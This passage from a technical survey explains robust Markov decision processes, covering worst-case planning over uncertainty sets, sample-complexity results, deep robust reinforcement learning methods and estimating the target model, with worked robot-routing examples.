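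The planner in this construction has no choices to make, so even evaluating a fixed policy is hard. The set is also convex, since each number ranges freely over an interval. The problem is hard because one number appears in several states. The tractability that Bagnell and colleagues found for convex sets therefore can't extend to convex sets that link states in this way.

Linked rows can also make memory useful, because a robot that sees the crate slide in the first cell learns something about the floor in the second. With a rectangular set, the robot can't learn about one cell from how another behaves, and the best worst-case policy needs only the current state.

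### When the best policy randomises

If the set is rectangular by state and action, at least one best policy is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in the same state. If the set is rectangular only by state, the best policy may have to randomise, as it did in the three-state example with p between 0.3 and 1.

Suppose the set of rows in a given state is convex. Always taking one action is then optimal there if that action is still the best one under the model that is worst for it. If no action meets this condition, randomising helps. With p between 0.3 and 1, left does worst at p = 0.3, where right would be better, and right does worst at p = 1, where left would be better, so the planner should mix them. If p can't fall below 0.6, left does worst at 0.6 but is still the better action there, so the planner should always go left.

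Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018) compare robust planning to a zero-sum game in which the planner chooses actions and an adversary chooses the least favourable transition probabilities. If the uncertainty set is rectangular by state and action, the adversary can in effect choose these probabilities after seeing the action, so the planner gains nothing by randomizing. When the same p governs both actions, the adversary must choose it before seeing which action is drawn, so randomizing can help.

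A better guarantee may not justify randomising in practice. Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a clinic, where the states are patients' health conditions and the actions are treatments. Doctors may be unwilling to leave part of a treatment decision to a random number generator. A clinic that insists on a deterministic policy may have to accept a lower guarantee.

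### How much source data the plan needs

So far the planner has known the source kernel exactly. A planner who has only samples from the source can estimate its rows from observed frequencies, draw the balls around the estimates and run the same algorithm. Shi and colleagues worked out how many samples this takes. They assume a simulator that can start from any state with any action, S states, A actions, and an allowed shortfall ε in the policy's guaranteed value. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the totals are:

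| Planning problem | Samples from the source |
|---|---|
| Ordinary planning, no uncertainty set | SA / ((1 − γ)³ε²) |
| Total variation ball, radius σ | SA / ((1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · ε²) |
| Chi-squared ball, radius σ | at most SA(1 + σ) / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |

For total variation, a matching lower bound means that no method can do substantially better over almost the whole range of radii. The worst-case plan never needs more samples than the ordinary one, and it needs fewer when the radius is large. At a radius of σ = 0.2, it needs half as many samples when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and one-twentieth as many when γ is 0.99.

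The saving arises because a total variation ball compresses the differences between states. Whatever the planner does, the worst case can send the process to the worst state with probability σ, so a good position is worth less. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest worst-case values, the best state's value is at most 1 plus γ times a mixture that puts weight σ on the lowest value. This gives R ≤ 1 + γ(1 − σ)R, and therefore

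R ≤ 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ))

For γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.2, the gap is at most 3.6, while without an uncertainty set it can approach 10. Shi and colleagues use a slightly looser form of this bound. When the gap is smaller, sampling errors in the rows have less effect. The same ε is also a larger fraction of the difference in value between good and bad policies, so part of the saving in samples comes from a less demanding accuracy target.

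Shi and colleagues show that with a chi-squared ball of radius around 1, the worst-case plan needs 1/(1 − γ) times as many samples as ordinary planning, or 10 times as many for γ = 0.9 and 100 times as many for γ = 0.99. Their upper and lower bounds don't match at other radii, but when the radius is very large, the lower bound also exceeds the number of samples ordinary planning needs.

Rare transitions account for much of the difference. Suppose the source sends the process to a disastrous state with probability 0.001. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 allows that probability to rise to 0.033. But about nine times in ten, the transition does not appear in 100 samples, and every distribution in a chi-squared ball around the observed frequencies then gives it probability zero. A total variation ball allows an extra σ of probability on the disastrous state whether or not the transition appears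 in the samples, so missing it changes the worst-case probability by only 0.001.

None of these samples come from the target. More source data brings the computed plan closer to the best worst-case plan for the chosen set, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the source and the target or show whether the set contains the target.

### States that the source data miss

Many planners don't have a simulator that can start anywhere. They have only records of past operation, or a training environment that they must explore step by step. For records that include every state-action pair, Shi and colleagues replace the factor SA with 1/μ, where μ is the rarest pair's share of the records. If 1,000 pairs are equally represented, the two factors are equal, but if the rarest pair makes up one record in a million, the amount of data required rises a thousandfold.

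Ordinary planning can often work despite such gaps, because it doesn't matter what a policy would do in a state it never reaches. The gaps are a bigger problem for worst-case planning, since the worst model may lead to states that are rarely or never visited in the source. Ghosh, Atia and Wang call this problem "information deficit" in *ORVIT* (2026). In the corridor example, a total variation ball includes models in which the robot falls down the stairwell, but the training data contain nothing about what it can still do at the foot of the stairs.

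Earlier work on exploring a training environment mostly avoided this problem by assumption. Some researchers assumed a fail state, a known dead end to which the worst case always leads, so the learner has nothing to discover there. Others assumed a limit on how much more often the worst case visits any state than the training environment does. Ghosh and colleagues need neither assumption for chi-squared and Kullback-Leibler balls. These balls contain only transitions that are possible in the source, so any state reachable in the worst case is also reachable in training, though perhaps very rarely.

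Their algorithm works in episodes of H steps. Before each episode, it estimates the source's rows from all transitions so far and runs robust value iteration, adding a bonus to the scores of rarely tried actions to encourage exploration. The algorithm then follows the resulting policy in the training environment and adds the new transitions to its data.

For chi-squared balls, the number of samples needed is proportional to H⁵(1 + σ)SA/ε², and Ghosh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. Their upper bound for Kullback-Leibler balls is much weaker. It is inversely proportional to the smallest positive transition probability in the source under the best robust policy, and contains a factor of exp(2H²), which is about 5 × 10²¹ for episodes of five steps. The lower bound has no such factor, so the true requirement may be far smaller, but the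 proven upper bound is too large to be useful for long tasks.

### Large and continuous problems

A table cannot list a value for every state when the state consists of a robot's joint angles and velocities. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with neural networks, but it is then difficult to carry out step 2 for infinitely many states and actions.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, adapted soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method in which one network chooses actions, others estimate their value, and the policy gets a bonus for staying random. Their version learns from a fixed set of source data and guards against a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius δ. As with total variation, one number is enough to find the worst case:

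lowest expectation = max over β ≥ 0 of { −β ln E[exp(−V/β)] − βδ }

Solving for β separately at every data point is slow, so Cui and colleagues train one network to predict it for all of them. In their tests, this took less than 2% of the exact version's training time and gave similar robustness. The formula takes the logarithm of an average over next states, but data from a continuous problem usually contain only one next state for each state-action pair. To estimate the average, they train a generative model on the data and draw several next states from it.

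The experiments used a million training transitions from the unchanged version of each of five simulated control tasks, then altered the simulators for testing. In LunarLander, where the task is to land a small spacecraft, DR-SAC earned an average reward of 240 after engine power was cut by 20%, while every other method fell below 180. With a 30% cut, DR-SAC earned 9.8 times as much as SAC. Unless DR-SAC did better with the 30% cut than with the 20% cut, SAC was earning about 25 or less, so the large ratio mostly reflects SAC's collapse. In HalfCheetah, a running task, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 when joint damping changed by up to half, while SAC fell below 5,950, a difference of about 6%.

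The added computing time is modest. Training on LunarLander took 36 minutes, compared with 16 for SAC and 238 for robust fitted Q-iteration, an earlier deep method built on total variation balls.

The comparison favours DR-SAC in one respect, the choice of radius. Cui and colleagues tried several radii on each task and kept the one that performed best, which was 0.5 for a swinging pendulum and 0.25 for LunarLander. On LunarLander they then used 0.25 for robust fitted Q-iteration too, although that method measures the radius in total variation, where the same number means something different. Choosing the radius by its results also requires altered environments to test in, which a planner facing an unknown target may not have. The formal guarantee doesn't cover all of these tests either. The pendulum simulator is deterministic, so a longer pendulum lies outside every Kullback-Leibler ball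 around the source, and the robustness to that change is an experimental finding.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) leaves training unchanged and does the worst-case planning while the agent acts. The method starts with an agent trained in the ordinary way and the model of the environment it learned. At each step, the planner simulates many possible action sequences. After each simulated move, it shifts the predicted next state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most lowers the agent's estimate of future reward. It then favors actions that still do well under these shifts. Because the radius limits only how far a state moves, the shifted states can include ones that the source never produces. The user can choose the radius after training.

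Longer simulations take the learned model into regions where it is unreliable, so Herremans and colleagues train several copies of the model and stop a simulation when the copies disagree too much. Without this check, the planner did worse than the unmodified agent on Reacher, a robot-arm task. When they changed properties such as mass, friction and damping, the planner with the check lost less performance than the unmodified agent on both tasks they tried, Reacher and the one-legged Hopper. Planning ahead without the adverse shifts often didn't help, though on Reacher it accounted for a significant part of the improvement.

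The method has no guarantee for simulations of more than one step, because it uses the ordinary value of shifted states instead of their worst-case value. The choice of radius also matters, since results on Hopper were stable for radii between 0.045 and 0.075 but got worse at 0.12. Planning time may be a harder limit for a real robot. With a 20-step planning horizon, each decision on Hopper took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds, depending on the graphics processor. That allows at most 11 decisions a second, and the settings listed for Hopper use a 40-step horizon.

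## What worst-case planning costs when the source is a poor match

Even a correctly computed worst-case plan can earn far less in the target than another plan would. The computation takes the uncertainty set as given, and when the source and target differ a lot, every radius the planner could choose for that set has a serious drawback.

### The radius dilemma

An uncertainty set around the source model contains the target only if its radius r is at least as large as the mismatch between the two. If the radius is smaller, the worst-case guarantee may not hold for the target. A set large enough to contain the target also contains models just as far from the source in the opposite direction. Two models in the set can therefore differ by as much as 2r, and the plan has to allow for the worse one.

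In the two-route example, we get the short route's worst-case value by subtracting the radius from the source's success probability and multiplying the result by 10. The planner takes the long route, worth 6, whenever that value is below 6.

| | Radius | Short route's worst case | Plan | Value promised | Value earned in the target | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A (source 0.5, target 0.9) | 0 | 5 | long | 6 | 6 | 9 |
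| Case A | 0.4 | 1 | long | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Case B (source 0.8, target 0.5) | 0 | 8 | short | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Case B | 0.1 | 7 | short | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Case B | 0.3 | 5 | long | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In case B, worst-case planning improves the result when the radius is above 0.2. A planner who trusts the source takes the short route and earns 5, while one who uses a radius of 0.3 takes the long route and earns 6, the most possible in the target. With a radius of 0.1, the planner still takes the short route and expects at least 7, but earns 5. With a radius between 0.2 and 0.3, the target model is outside the uncertainty set, but the planner still chooses the best route and correctly expects 6, because the long route's value doesn't depend on the uncertain probability.

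In case A the planner loses 3 at every radius. The short route looks worse than the long one even under the source, and increasing the radius can only lower its worst-case value. At a radius of 0.4 the set contains the target, where the short route earns 9, but the planner scores each route by its minimum over the set, so including the target can't raise the short route's score. The radius doesn't cause this loss, because a planner who trusts the source also chooses the long route.

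Pessimism can lower the reward when the source is a good model. Suppose the source is still 0.8 but the target is 0.9. A planner who trusts the source earns 9, while one who allows for a mismatch of 0.3 takes the long route and earns 6. The source and the radius are the same as in case B, where the long route was right, so the planner can't tell the two cases apart without data from the target.

### How much value a covering set can lose

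Suppose the radius r is large enough for the set to contain the target T. Let π* be the best policy for the target, π_w the worst-case plan, and W the model in the set that is least favourable to π*. Then

V_T(π*) − V_T(π_w) ≤ V_T(π*) − min over P of V_P(π_w) ≤ V_T(π*) − V_W(π*) ≤ 2γr/(1 − γ)²

The first inequality holds because T is in the set, so π_w earns at least its guaranteed value in T. The second holds because no policy has a higher guaranteed value than π_w, and the guaranteed value of π* is V_W(π*). The last step follows from applying the simulation lemma to π* with an error of 2r, since T and W each lie within r of the source and are therefore at most 2r apart.

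With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the bound is 54, but no policy can earn more than 10. The bound drops below 10 only when r is under about 0.056. For r = 0.3, Lobel and Parr's exact version of the lemma gives 8.4, which is below the maximum but still allows the plan to lose most of the available value.

The earlier bound on the loss from trusting the source has the same form, with the mismatch e in place of the radius r. The two linear bounds are equal when the radius equals the mismatch, and doubling the radius to be safe doubles the bound for worst-case planning. With the exact version, the order reverses and trusting the source has the larger bound. At a mismatch of 0.3, that bound is 14.6, which is too large to rule out any possible loss.

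These figures compare worst cases and don't predict actual performance. In the two-route example, which has a single decision, the same argument limits the loss to 2r times the range of rewards, which is 8 in case A and 6 in case B. The actual losses are 3 and 0. In the three-state example, with independent rows and a radius just large enough to include the target, the worst-case plan earns exactly the 1.42 it guarantees, while going right would have earned 3.32.

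### Shifts with a direction

A ball allows equally large shifts towards success and failure, but planners often know more about the shift than its size. Suppose the source gives the short route a success probability of 0.8, and the engineers deliberately added extra obstacles to the simulator, so they expect the real building to be no harder. The set then runs from 0.8 to 1 instead of from 0.5 to 1, the short route's worst case is 8, and the planner takes it. In case A, though, knowing the direction isn't enough, because the success probability could still be as low as 0.5 and the planner would need to know that it is above 0.6.

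Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, warn that guarding against too large a set of shifts raises the loss on the shifts that actually occur. They propose letting a domain expert specify which variables can change between environments, and then limiting how much those variables can change. Their example is two hospitals whose patients differ in age but respond to a drug the same way at any given age.

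Suppose 30% of the source hospital's patients are old, and that 60% of old patients and 90% of young ones recover. The overall recovery rate is 0.81. A total variation ball of radius 0.2 around the joint distribution of ages and outcomes contains models with a recovery rate of 0.61, because it allows 0.2 of the probability to shift from recovery to failure. If only the age distribution can change, within the same radius, the share of old patients is at most 0.5 and the lowest recovery rate is 0.75.

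Much of the pessimism disappears, but the ball around the age distribution still includes shifts in both directions. If the new hospital has younger patients, its recovery rate could be 0.87, and the planner would still prepare for 0.75. The restriction also depends on the expert. The set excludes the possibility that the drug works less well in the new hospital, as the structured sets in earlier sections would. Singh and colleagues also assume that there are no unmeasured common causes and that nothing else in the model influences the shifting variables.

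### Comparing with a baseline

Worst-case planning ignores how much reward the planner gives up in models better than the worst one. Suppose a robot's present route goes through a doorway and earns 8 if the door is open. A new route through the same doorway would earn 10, and both earn nothing if the door is closed. A long route that avoids the doorway always earns 6. The door is open with probability 0.8 in the source, and the uncertainty set has radius 0.3, so the lowest probability it allows is 0.5. The worst-case values are then 4 for the present route, 5 for the new one and 6 for the long one, and the planner chooses the long route. If the door is actually open with probability 0.9 in the target, the robot earns 6, when its present route would have earned 7.2 on average.

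Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, replace the worst-case value with the worst-case improvement over a baseline policy π_B, usually the one already in use:

max over policies π of { min over kernels P in the set of [V_P(π) − V_P(π_B)] }

Both policies face the same kernel, so uncertainty that affects them equally largely cancels. If the door is open with probability p, the new route improves on the present one by 10p − 8p = 2p, which is at least 1. Switching to the long route instead could lose 2. The best choice is to randomise. A robot that takes the new route four times in five and the long route otherwise improves on the present route by 1.2 whatever p is. Petrik and colleagues prove that in some problems a randomised policy guarantees an improvement when no deterministic policy can.

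An older test accepts a new policy only if the policy's lowest value over the uncertainty set is at least the baseline's highest value. The new route fails because its lowest value is 5 and the present route can be worth 8. The present route would also fail if it were compared with itself.

The baseline policy's improvement over itself is zero, so the solution never earns less than the baseline in the target, provided the set contains the target. But finding the solution is NP-hard even for sets rectangular by state and action, because a single kernel has to minimize the difference between two policies' values. Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes the transition rows the baseline uses are exact. The baseline's value is then constant, and the problem becomes ordinary worst-case planning, which takes polynomial time. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because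 the available data usually come from running the baseline. In a transfer problem, that argument holds only if the baseline has already run in the target, because data from running it in the source don't make its rows accurate for the target.

The two-route example shows another limit. In both case A and case B, neither route is better than the other across the whole set, so the method always keeps the baseline. The robot earns 9 in case A and 5 in case B if the baseline is the short route, and 6 in both cases if it is the long route. Planning by regret against a baseline favors the existing policy, and improves on it only when the uncertainty affects the old and new policies in similar ways.

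### When every step can be the worst

In a long task, small allowances for error at each step can add up to an extreme scenario. Suppose a robot must complete ten steps in a row and earns 10 if they all succeed. Each step succeeds with probability 0.95 in the source, so the whole task succeeds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. With a total variation radius of 0.1, each step's probability can fall to 0.85. A rectangular set allows all ten to fall at once, which reduces the probability of completing the task to 0.85¹⁰, or 0.20. If the robot can decline the task for a guaranteed reward of 3, it would still try when planning with the source model, where trying has an expected reward of 6.0, but would decline when planning for the worst case, where the expected reward is 2.0.

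Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, consider it rare for every parameter to take its worst value at once. Their uncertainty set keeps the allowance for each state but limits how many states can depart from the source model. The chance of success is 0.54 if one of the ten steps is bad and 0.38 if four are. With a limit of four, the guaranteed value of trying is 3.8, so the robot attempts the task.

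They derive the limit from a probability calculation. If departures are independent and m of them are expected in total, then with probability at least 1 − δ their number is no more than

m + (L/3) · (1 + √(1 + 18m/L)), where L = ln(1/δ)

If each of the ten steps has a 10% chance of departing from the source, then m = 1. For δ = 0.05 the formula gives 4.6, so a limit of four is enough (an exact binomial calculation gives three). As the task gets longer, the limit becomes a smaller fraction of the steps. For 100 steps with the same chance of departure, the limit is 18, whereas a rectangular set would allow all 100 to depart.

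Mannor and colleagues study two versions of the problem. If nature has to choose the affected states in advance, finding the best policy is NP-hard even when each state's uncertainty set is a line segment, though it takes only polynomial time if the rewards alone are uncertain. In the other version, nature chooses as the task unfolds, and the planner sees each departure after it happens. The planner can then work backwards from the last step, keeping a separate value for each combination of state and remaining departures, d. For each action, nature has two options:

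- keep to the source model and still have d departures left, or
- use the worst row in the state's set and have d − 1 left.

The planner scores each action by the lower of the two results and takes the action with the highest score. If the limit is k, the table of values is k + 1 times as large as it is when planning on the source alone.

The efficient version depends on counting departures from the source model. Grand-Clément points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a planner normally can't do this, because it sees the next state but not the probabilities that produced it. If a robot slips once, the cause could be a floor worse than the model assumes or just bad luck. Mannor and colleagues restrict this version to cases where departures are visible, such as a storm on a helicopter's route, or where the event would be very unlikely under the source model.

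In one simulation, a shop with room for 20 items expects ten customers a day, but on some days 20 arrive at once. Over 100 days, a policy that planned for a limited number of rushes, close to the number expected, did about as well as the best policy for a planner who knew how often rushes occur. Policies that ignored rushes or prepared for one every day did worse.

The simulated rushes were independent from day to day, as the theory requires, but the effects of a change of environment usually aren't independent. If the new floor is slippery, it is slippery at every step, and all ten success probabilities can fall to 0.85 together. The robot with a limit of four then gives up a certain 3 for an attempt worth 2.0, although its guarantee was 3.8. Choosing the limit therefore poses the same dilemma as choosing the radius. A planner who suspects a single common cause does better to link the rows,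 as Grand-Clément's account of k-rectangular sets allows. These sets generalise the limit on departures by keeping track of which models remain compatible with the transition probabilities revealed so far, so a slippery first cell can rule out a rough second one. This again requires the planner to observe the probabilities themselves.

### When policies tie

As the radius grows, the planner's actions have less effect on the worst case. The gap between the best and worst states' values is at most 1/(1 − γ(1 − σ)), the limit given earlier. For the braking robot on a 10-centimetre grid, the total variation radius σ is 0.64, so with γ = 0.9 the limit is only 1.5. At a radius of 1, every action leads to the worst state in the worst case, so the planner compares actions only by their immediate rewards. Actions can tie even at a smaller radius. In the three-state example, a radius of 0.8 on the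 two rows out of the start lowers the guaranteed value of both left and right to 0.

A standard algorithm then returns one of the tied policies arbitrarily. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example of how much reward this can lose. A robot starts in a state with no reward, and a second state pays 1 per step. One action reaches the second state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. From the second state the robot returns to the first half the time. In the worst case, ξ = 0, both actions are worth nothing, so both are optimal. For any larger ξ, the second action is better. With γ = 0.9, the two actions are worth 1.4 and 2.5 at ξ = 0.1, and 4.5 and 6.2 at ξ = 0.5.

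Abate and colleagues say one policy strictly dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They look for a worst-case optimal policy that no other policy strictly dominates. Their algorithm first finds all the worst-case optimal policies, then keeps those with the highest value under the most favourable model. If several remain, it compares how quickly their values rise as the model moves away from the worst case and, if necessary, how slowly they fall as it moves away from the best case.

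They tested the idea on a grid where a robot has two versions of each move. One slips with a fixed probability p, and the other with a probability between a lower figure and p. Both have the same worst case, but the second may slip less often, so it is the only sensible choice. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing such models, selected the second version in 85% to 90% of states when the model file listed it first, but in only 21% to 23% when it was listed last. With the added pass for the best case, it selected the second version in every state. The extra pass raised the running time from about 49 to 54 seconds on a grid of 10,000 states, but nearly doubled it on small grids.

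A planner using rectangular sets has little reason to skip this step, but it recovers only a small part of the performance lost to pessimism. It applies only when worst-case values are exactly equal, so an option that is better by 0.01 in the worst case is still chosen, however much worse it is elsewhere. In case A, at a radius of 0.4, the long route is ahead by 6 to 1 in the worst case, so there is no tie to break. Abate and colleagues leave near-ties to future work.

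Their criterion also doesn't depend on which models the planner finds plausible. With a radius of 0.8 in the three-state example, the chance of reaching the good state can be anywhere from 0 to 1 for both left and right. They tie in both the best and worst cases, and neither dominates the other. Under the source model, however, the chance is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, so a planner could break the tie by choosing the policy that does best on the source.

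### Averaging over models

Robotics researchers often replace the minimum with an average. They draw the simulator's friction, masses and delays at random in each training run and look for the policy with the highest average reward over all the runs. This is domain randomisation:

max over policies π of { average of V_P(π) over kernels P drawn from a chosen distribution }

A worst-case plan depends on how far the uncertainty set extends, so a disastrous but very unlikely model can determine the whole plan. That model hardly affects an averaged plan, which weights each model by its probability. However, a planner who averages gives up the worst-case guarantee and has to choose a distribution, and a poorly chosen distribution can lead to as bad a plan as a poorly chosen radius.

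Averaging leads to the wrong choice in both cases of the two-route example. In case A, suppose the planner averages over success probabilities spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The mean is 0.5, so the short route is worth 5 on average and the planner takes the long one. In case B, an even spread from 0.5 to 1 has a mean of 0.75, so the planner takes the short route and earns 5. With a single decision, only the mean matters, so an even spread around the source leads to the same choice as trusting the source. But if the success probability is 0.8 in the source and 0.9 in the target, the averaged plan takes the short route and earns 9, while the worst-case plan with a radius of 0.3 earned 6.

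The spread across simulators also matters over many steps, because one parameter can affect every step. If each of the ten steps in the earlier task succeeds with probability 0.95 in half the simulators and 0.85 in the other half, the task succeeds in 40% of runs on average. A single model with the mean probability of 0.90 gives 35%.

A policy with memory gains more because it can learn which kind of environment it is in. Suppose a robot has to cross the building ten times, and training draws the short route's success probability as either 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances. The robot could try the short route once, keep using it if that trip succeeds, and otherwise take the long route for the remaining trips. This earns 68.9 on average, while ten long trips earn 60. In case A, where the target's probability is 0.9, it earns 87.3. If the probability is 0.1, it earns 50.5, which is less than 60,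 so a planner who considers only the worst case refuses the trial. The robot gains by using the target's behaviour as data, and changing the radius around the source cannot provide that data.

### When pessimism pays

Worst-case planning can also improve the planner's performance in the target. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, compare it with empirical risk minimisation, which chooses the decision with the lowest average loss in the source data. They bound the excess loss in a particular target, relative to the best decision there, whereas earlier theory mostly measured performance in the source or in the worst case over the set. They use the Wasserstein distance and study one-off decisions, so their results don't cover errors that compound over many steps.

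Let d be the distance between source and target, and let K be the most that the loss can change per unit of distance. Apart from sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the bounds are:

| Method | Bound on the excess loss in the target |
|---|---|
| Empirical risk minimisation | K · d + gap |
| Worst-case decision, radius r | K · (distance from the target to the ball) + penalty + gap |

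The gap is the lowest achievable loss in the source minus the lowest achievable loss in the target, and no method can change it. The penalty is how much the loss of the source's best decision can rise within the ball. As the radius grows, the distance from the target to the ball falls to zero, but the penalty rises. Once the ball contains the target, increasing the radius further can only make the bound worse.

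Both bounds apply to the two-route example if we count the loss as 10 minus the reward. In case A, the bound is 7 for trusting the source and 3 for a radius of 0.4. The penalty is zero because the source's best decision is the long route, whose loss never changes. Both planners choose that route and lose 3, so the smaller bound does not come from a better decision. In case B, the bound is 1 for both planners at every radius up to 0.3, but trusting the source loses 1 while the planner with a radius of 0.3 loses nothing.

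A smaller bound is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a better decision. Li and colleagues also give an example where the worst-case bound is never smaller than the ordinary one, and both methods lead to the same decision at any radius below 1. Still, the bounds show that pessimism might help when the penalty for covering the target is smaller than the loss from leaving it out.

Simulations by Li and colleagues suggest that unequal costs of error are a common reason worst-case planning does better than empirical risk minimisation. In their example, a shop stocks two products with an average demand of 50 each and has room for 105 items. An unsold item costs 1, and an unmet order costs 3 for the first product and 5 for the second. They shifted average demand by a known distance in 500 random directions. Worst-case planning moved stock towards the second product, which increased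 losses when demand rose mainly for the first. But the savings on expensive shortages were larger than the losses in other directions, and the advantage over empirical risk minimisation grew with the size of the shift.

The shop's uncertainty set contained only changes in average demand. With an unrestricted Wasserstein ball, the worst-case order for this kind of problem is the same as the ordinary one, so the benefit of worst-case planning depended on knowing what form the shift would take. For shifts in some directions, too large a radius also made worst-case orders worse than ordinary ones. When demand rose mainly for the first product, the gap grew as the planner overestimated the shift by up to a factor of four.

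Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a network of ten stores, which could order stock in advance or pay 30 per item for emergency orders. Demand was higher in the target, and worst-case planning generally lowered total costs when the planner underestimated the increase. When the planner overestimated it and advance orders cost only 5 per item, worst-case planning led to overstocking and cost substantially more than ignoring the shift. The gap shrank as advance orders got more expensive, because the worst-case planner then bought less extra stock.

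## Estimating the target model and planning on the estimate

In case A of the two-route example, the worst-case planner takes the long route at every radius, even though the short route succeeds nine times in ten in the target environment. A few trips down the short route would reveal this. Direct estimation uses such trips to build a model of the target environment, then plans with that model.

### From counts to a plan

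The plain version of the method has four steps:

1. Record transitions in the target. Each record holds a state, the action taken there and the next state.
2. For every state and action, count how often each next state followed.
3. Divide each count by the total for that state and action. The result is the estimated row.
4. Run ordinary value iteration on the estimated kernel and use the resulting policy.

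In the three-state example with p = 0.3 in the target, suppose 20 trials of "left" end in the good state 6 times and 20 trials of "right" end there 15 times. The estimated probabilities are 0.3 and 0.75, so the plan chooses "right", with a predicted value of 3.55. The true probability for "right" is 0.7, so the plan earns 3.32, but no policy could earn more.

Step 3 can't be computed for a state and action that never occur in the data, because it would divide zero by zero. Awad and colleagues fill the row for that state and action with either the source model's row or equal probabilities for all states. Value iteration gives the filled row the same weight as a row estimated from thousands of transitions, which causes problems discussed below.

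### A bound on the loss

Planning on a wrong model loses at most twice the gap that the simulation lemma allows for a single policy. Here the wrong model is the estimate. If e is the largest total variation distance between its rows and the target's, the plug-in plan loses at most

2γe/(1 − γ)²

Awad and colleagues prove a limit of 4e/(1 − γ)², which is 2.2 times as large when γ = 0.9. Their limit also applies to plans made for the worst case in a set around the estimate, when those plans are judged by their worst value over an equally large set around the target.

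This bound has the same form as the bound for a worst-case plan on a source-centred set that covers the target, which is 2γr/(1 − γ)² for a set of radius r. That radius can't be smaller than the mismatch, so the plug-in plan has the better guarantee once the estimation error e falls below the mismatch. More target data drives e and the bound on the plug-in plan's loss towards zero, but it doesn't reduce the mismatch between source and target.

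The crossing point is less favourable to estimation if we use Lobel and Parr's exact version of the simulation lemma. For γ = 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.3, the covering set has a bound of 8.4, and the plug-in bound is lower only when e is under about 0.08. The linear bounds cross at 0.3, but both are uninformative there because they are far above the largest possible loss.

### How many samples a small error takes

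Suppose an action can lead to S different states and the planner observes it n times. The total variation distance between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities equals the largest amount by which the frequency of any group of states exceeds the group's probability. Leaving out the empty group and the group of all states, there are 2^S − 2 groups. For any one of them, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an excess of R or more to exp(−2nR²). Adding up these chances gives the inequality of Weissman and colleagues: the distance is below R with probability at least 1 − δ if

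n ≥ ln((2^S − 2)/δ) / (2R²)

For δ = 0.05, the formula gives these numbers of samples per state and action:

| Possible next states | Error below 0.3 | Error below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 185 |
| 5 | 36 | 320 |
| 240 | 941 | 8,468 |

A problem with 240 states and two actions has 480 rows. To make all 480 accurate at once, the planner divides δ by 480, which raises the number of transitions needed per row for an error of 0.3 only from 941 to 976. But the total is then about 468,000 transitions, spread evenly over the rows. A robot that takes one action per second would need five and a half days to collect them, or seven weeks for an error of 0.1.

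These figures are loose, partly because the formula doesn't distinguish likely next states from unlikely ones. Suppose an action leads to one of five states with a total probability of 0.99, and the other 235 states share the remaining 0.01. With 100 samples, the formula guarantees only that the error is below 0.92. The average error is at most about 0.11, because the 235 rare states can add no more than 0.01 to it. *A sharp estimate of the binomial mean absolute deviation with applications* works out this effect for a single outcome. The average error in the outcome's frequency grows like the square root of its probability over most of the range, but only in proportion to the probability when the outcome is very rare.

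A planner who doesn't know that five states dominate can still benefit. Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer derive error bounds from the observed frequencies alone. The bounds assume nothing about the distribution, which may have infinitely many outcomes. Their main quantity is the half-norm, the square of the sum of the frequencies' square roots. It equals 1 when a single outcome accounts for all the data and 5 when five outcomes occur equally often, so it works as an effective number of outcomes.

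Total variation is also a stricter standard than planning needs. An estimated row affects the plan only through the expected value of the next state. For a fixed table of values between 0 and 10, the standard error of that expectation is at most 5/√n, whether there are five next states or 240. To bring the plug-in bound down to a loss of 1 with γ = 0.9, the error e has to be below 0.0056, which by the total variation formula takes 2.7 million samples per row. For the same loss, the requirement that Shi and colleagues give for ordinary planning, 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), is 1,000 samples per row before constants and logarithmic factors. The total variation formula therefore doesn't show that direct estimation is impractical.

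### Ten trips down the short route

In the two-route example, the robot can make ten trial trips down the short route in the target. If at least seven succeed, the planner takes the short route, since its estimated value is then at least 7 and the long route is worth 6. If six succeed, the routes tie, and we have the planner take the long one.

In case A, where the true probability is 0.9, at least seven trips succeed with probability 0.987, so the plug-in plan earns 0.987 × 9 + 0.013 × 6 = 8.96 on average. In case B, where the true probability is 0.5, at least seven trips succeed with probability 0.172, and the planner then makes the worse choice. The average is 0.172 × 5 + 0.828 × 6 = 5.83.

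| Plan | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the source | 6 | 5 |
| Worst case, radius equal to the mismatch | 6 | 6 |
| Plug-in, 1 trial | 8.70 | 5.50 |
| Plug-in, 10 trials | 8.96 | 5.83 |
| Plug-in, 100 trials | 9.00 | 5.98 |
| Best available | 9 | 6 |

Ten trials guarantee only that the estimate's error is below 0.43 at 95% confidence. This bound is larger than the mismatch in either case, so a comparison of guarantees would favour the source-centred set in both. But the plug-in plan earns almost 3 more in case A, because the estimate only has to fall on the right side of 0.6 there.

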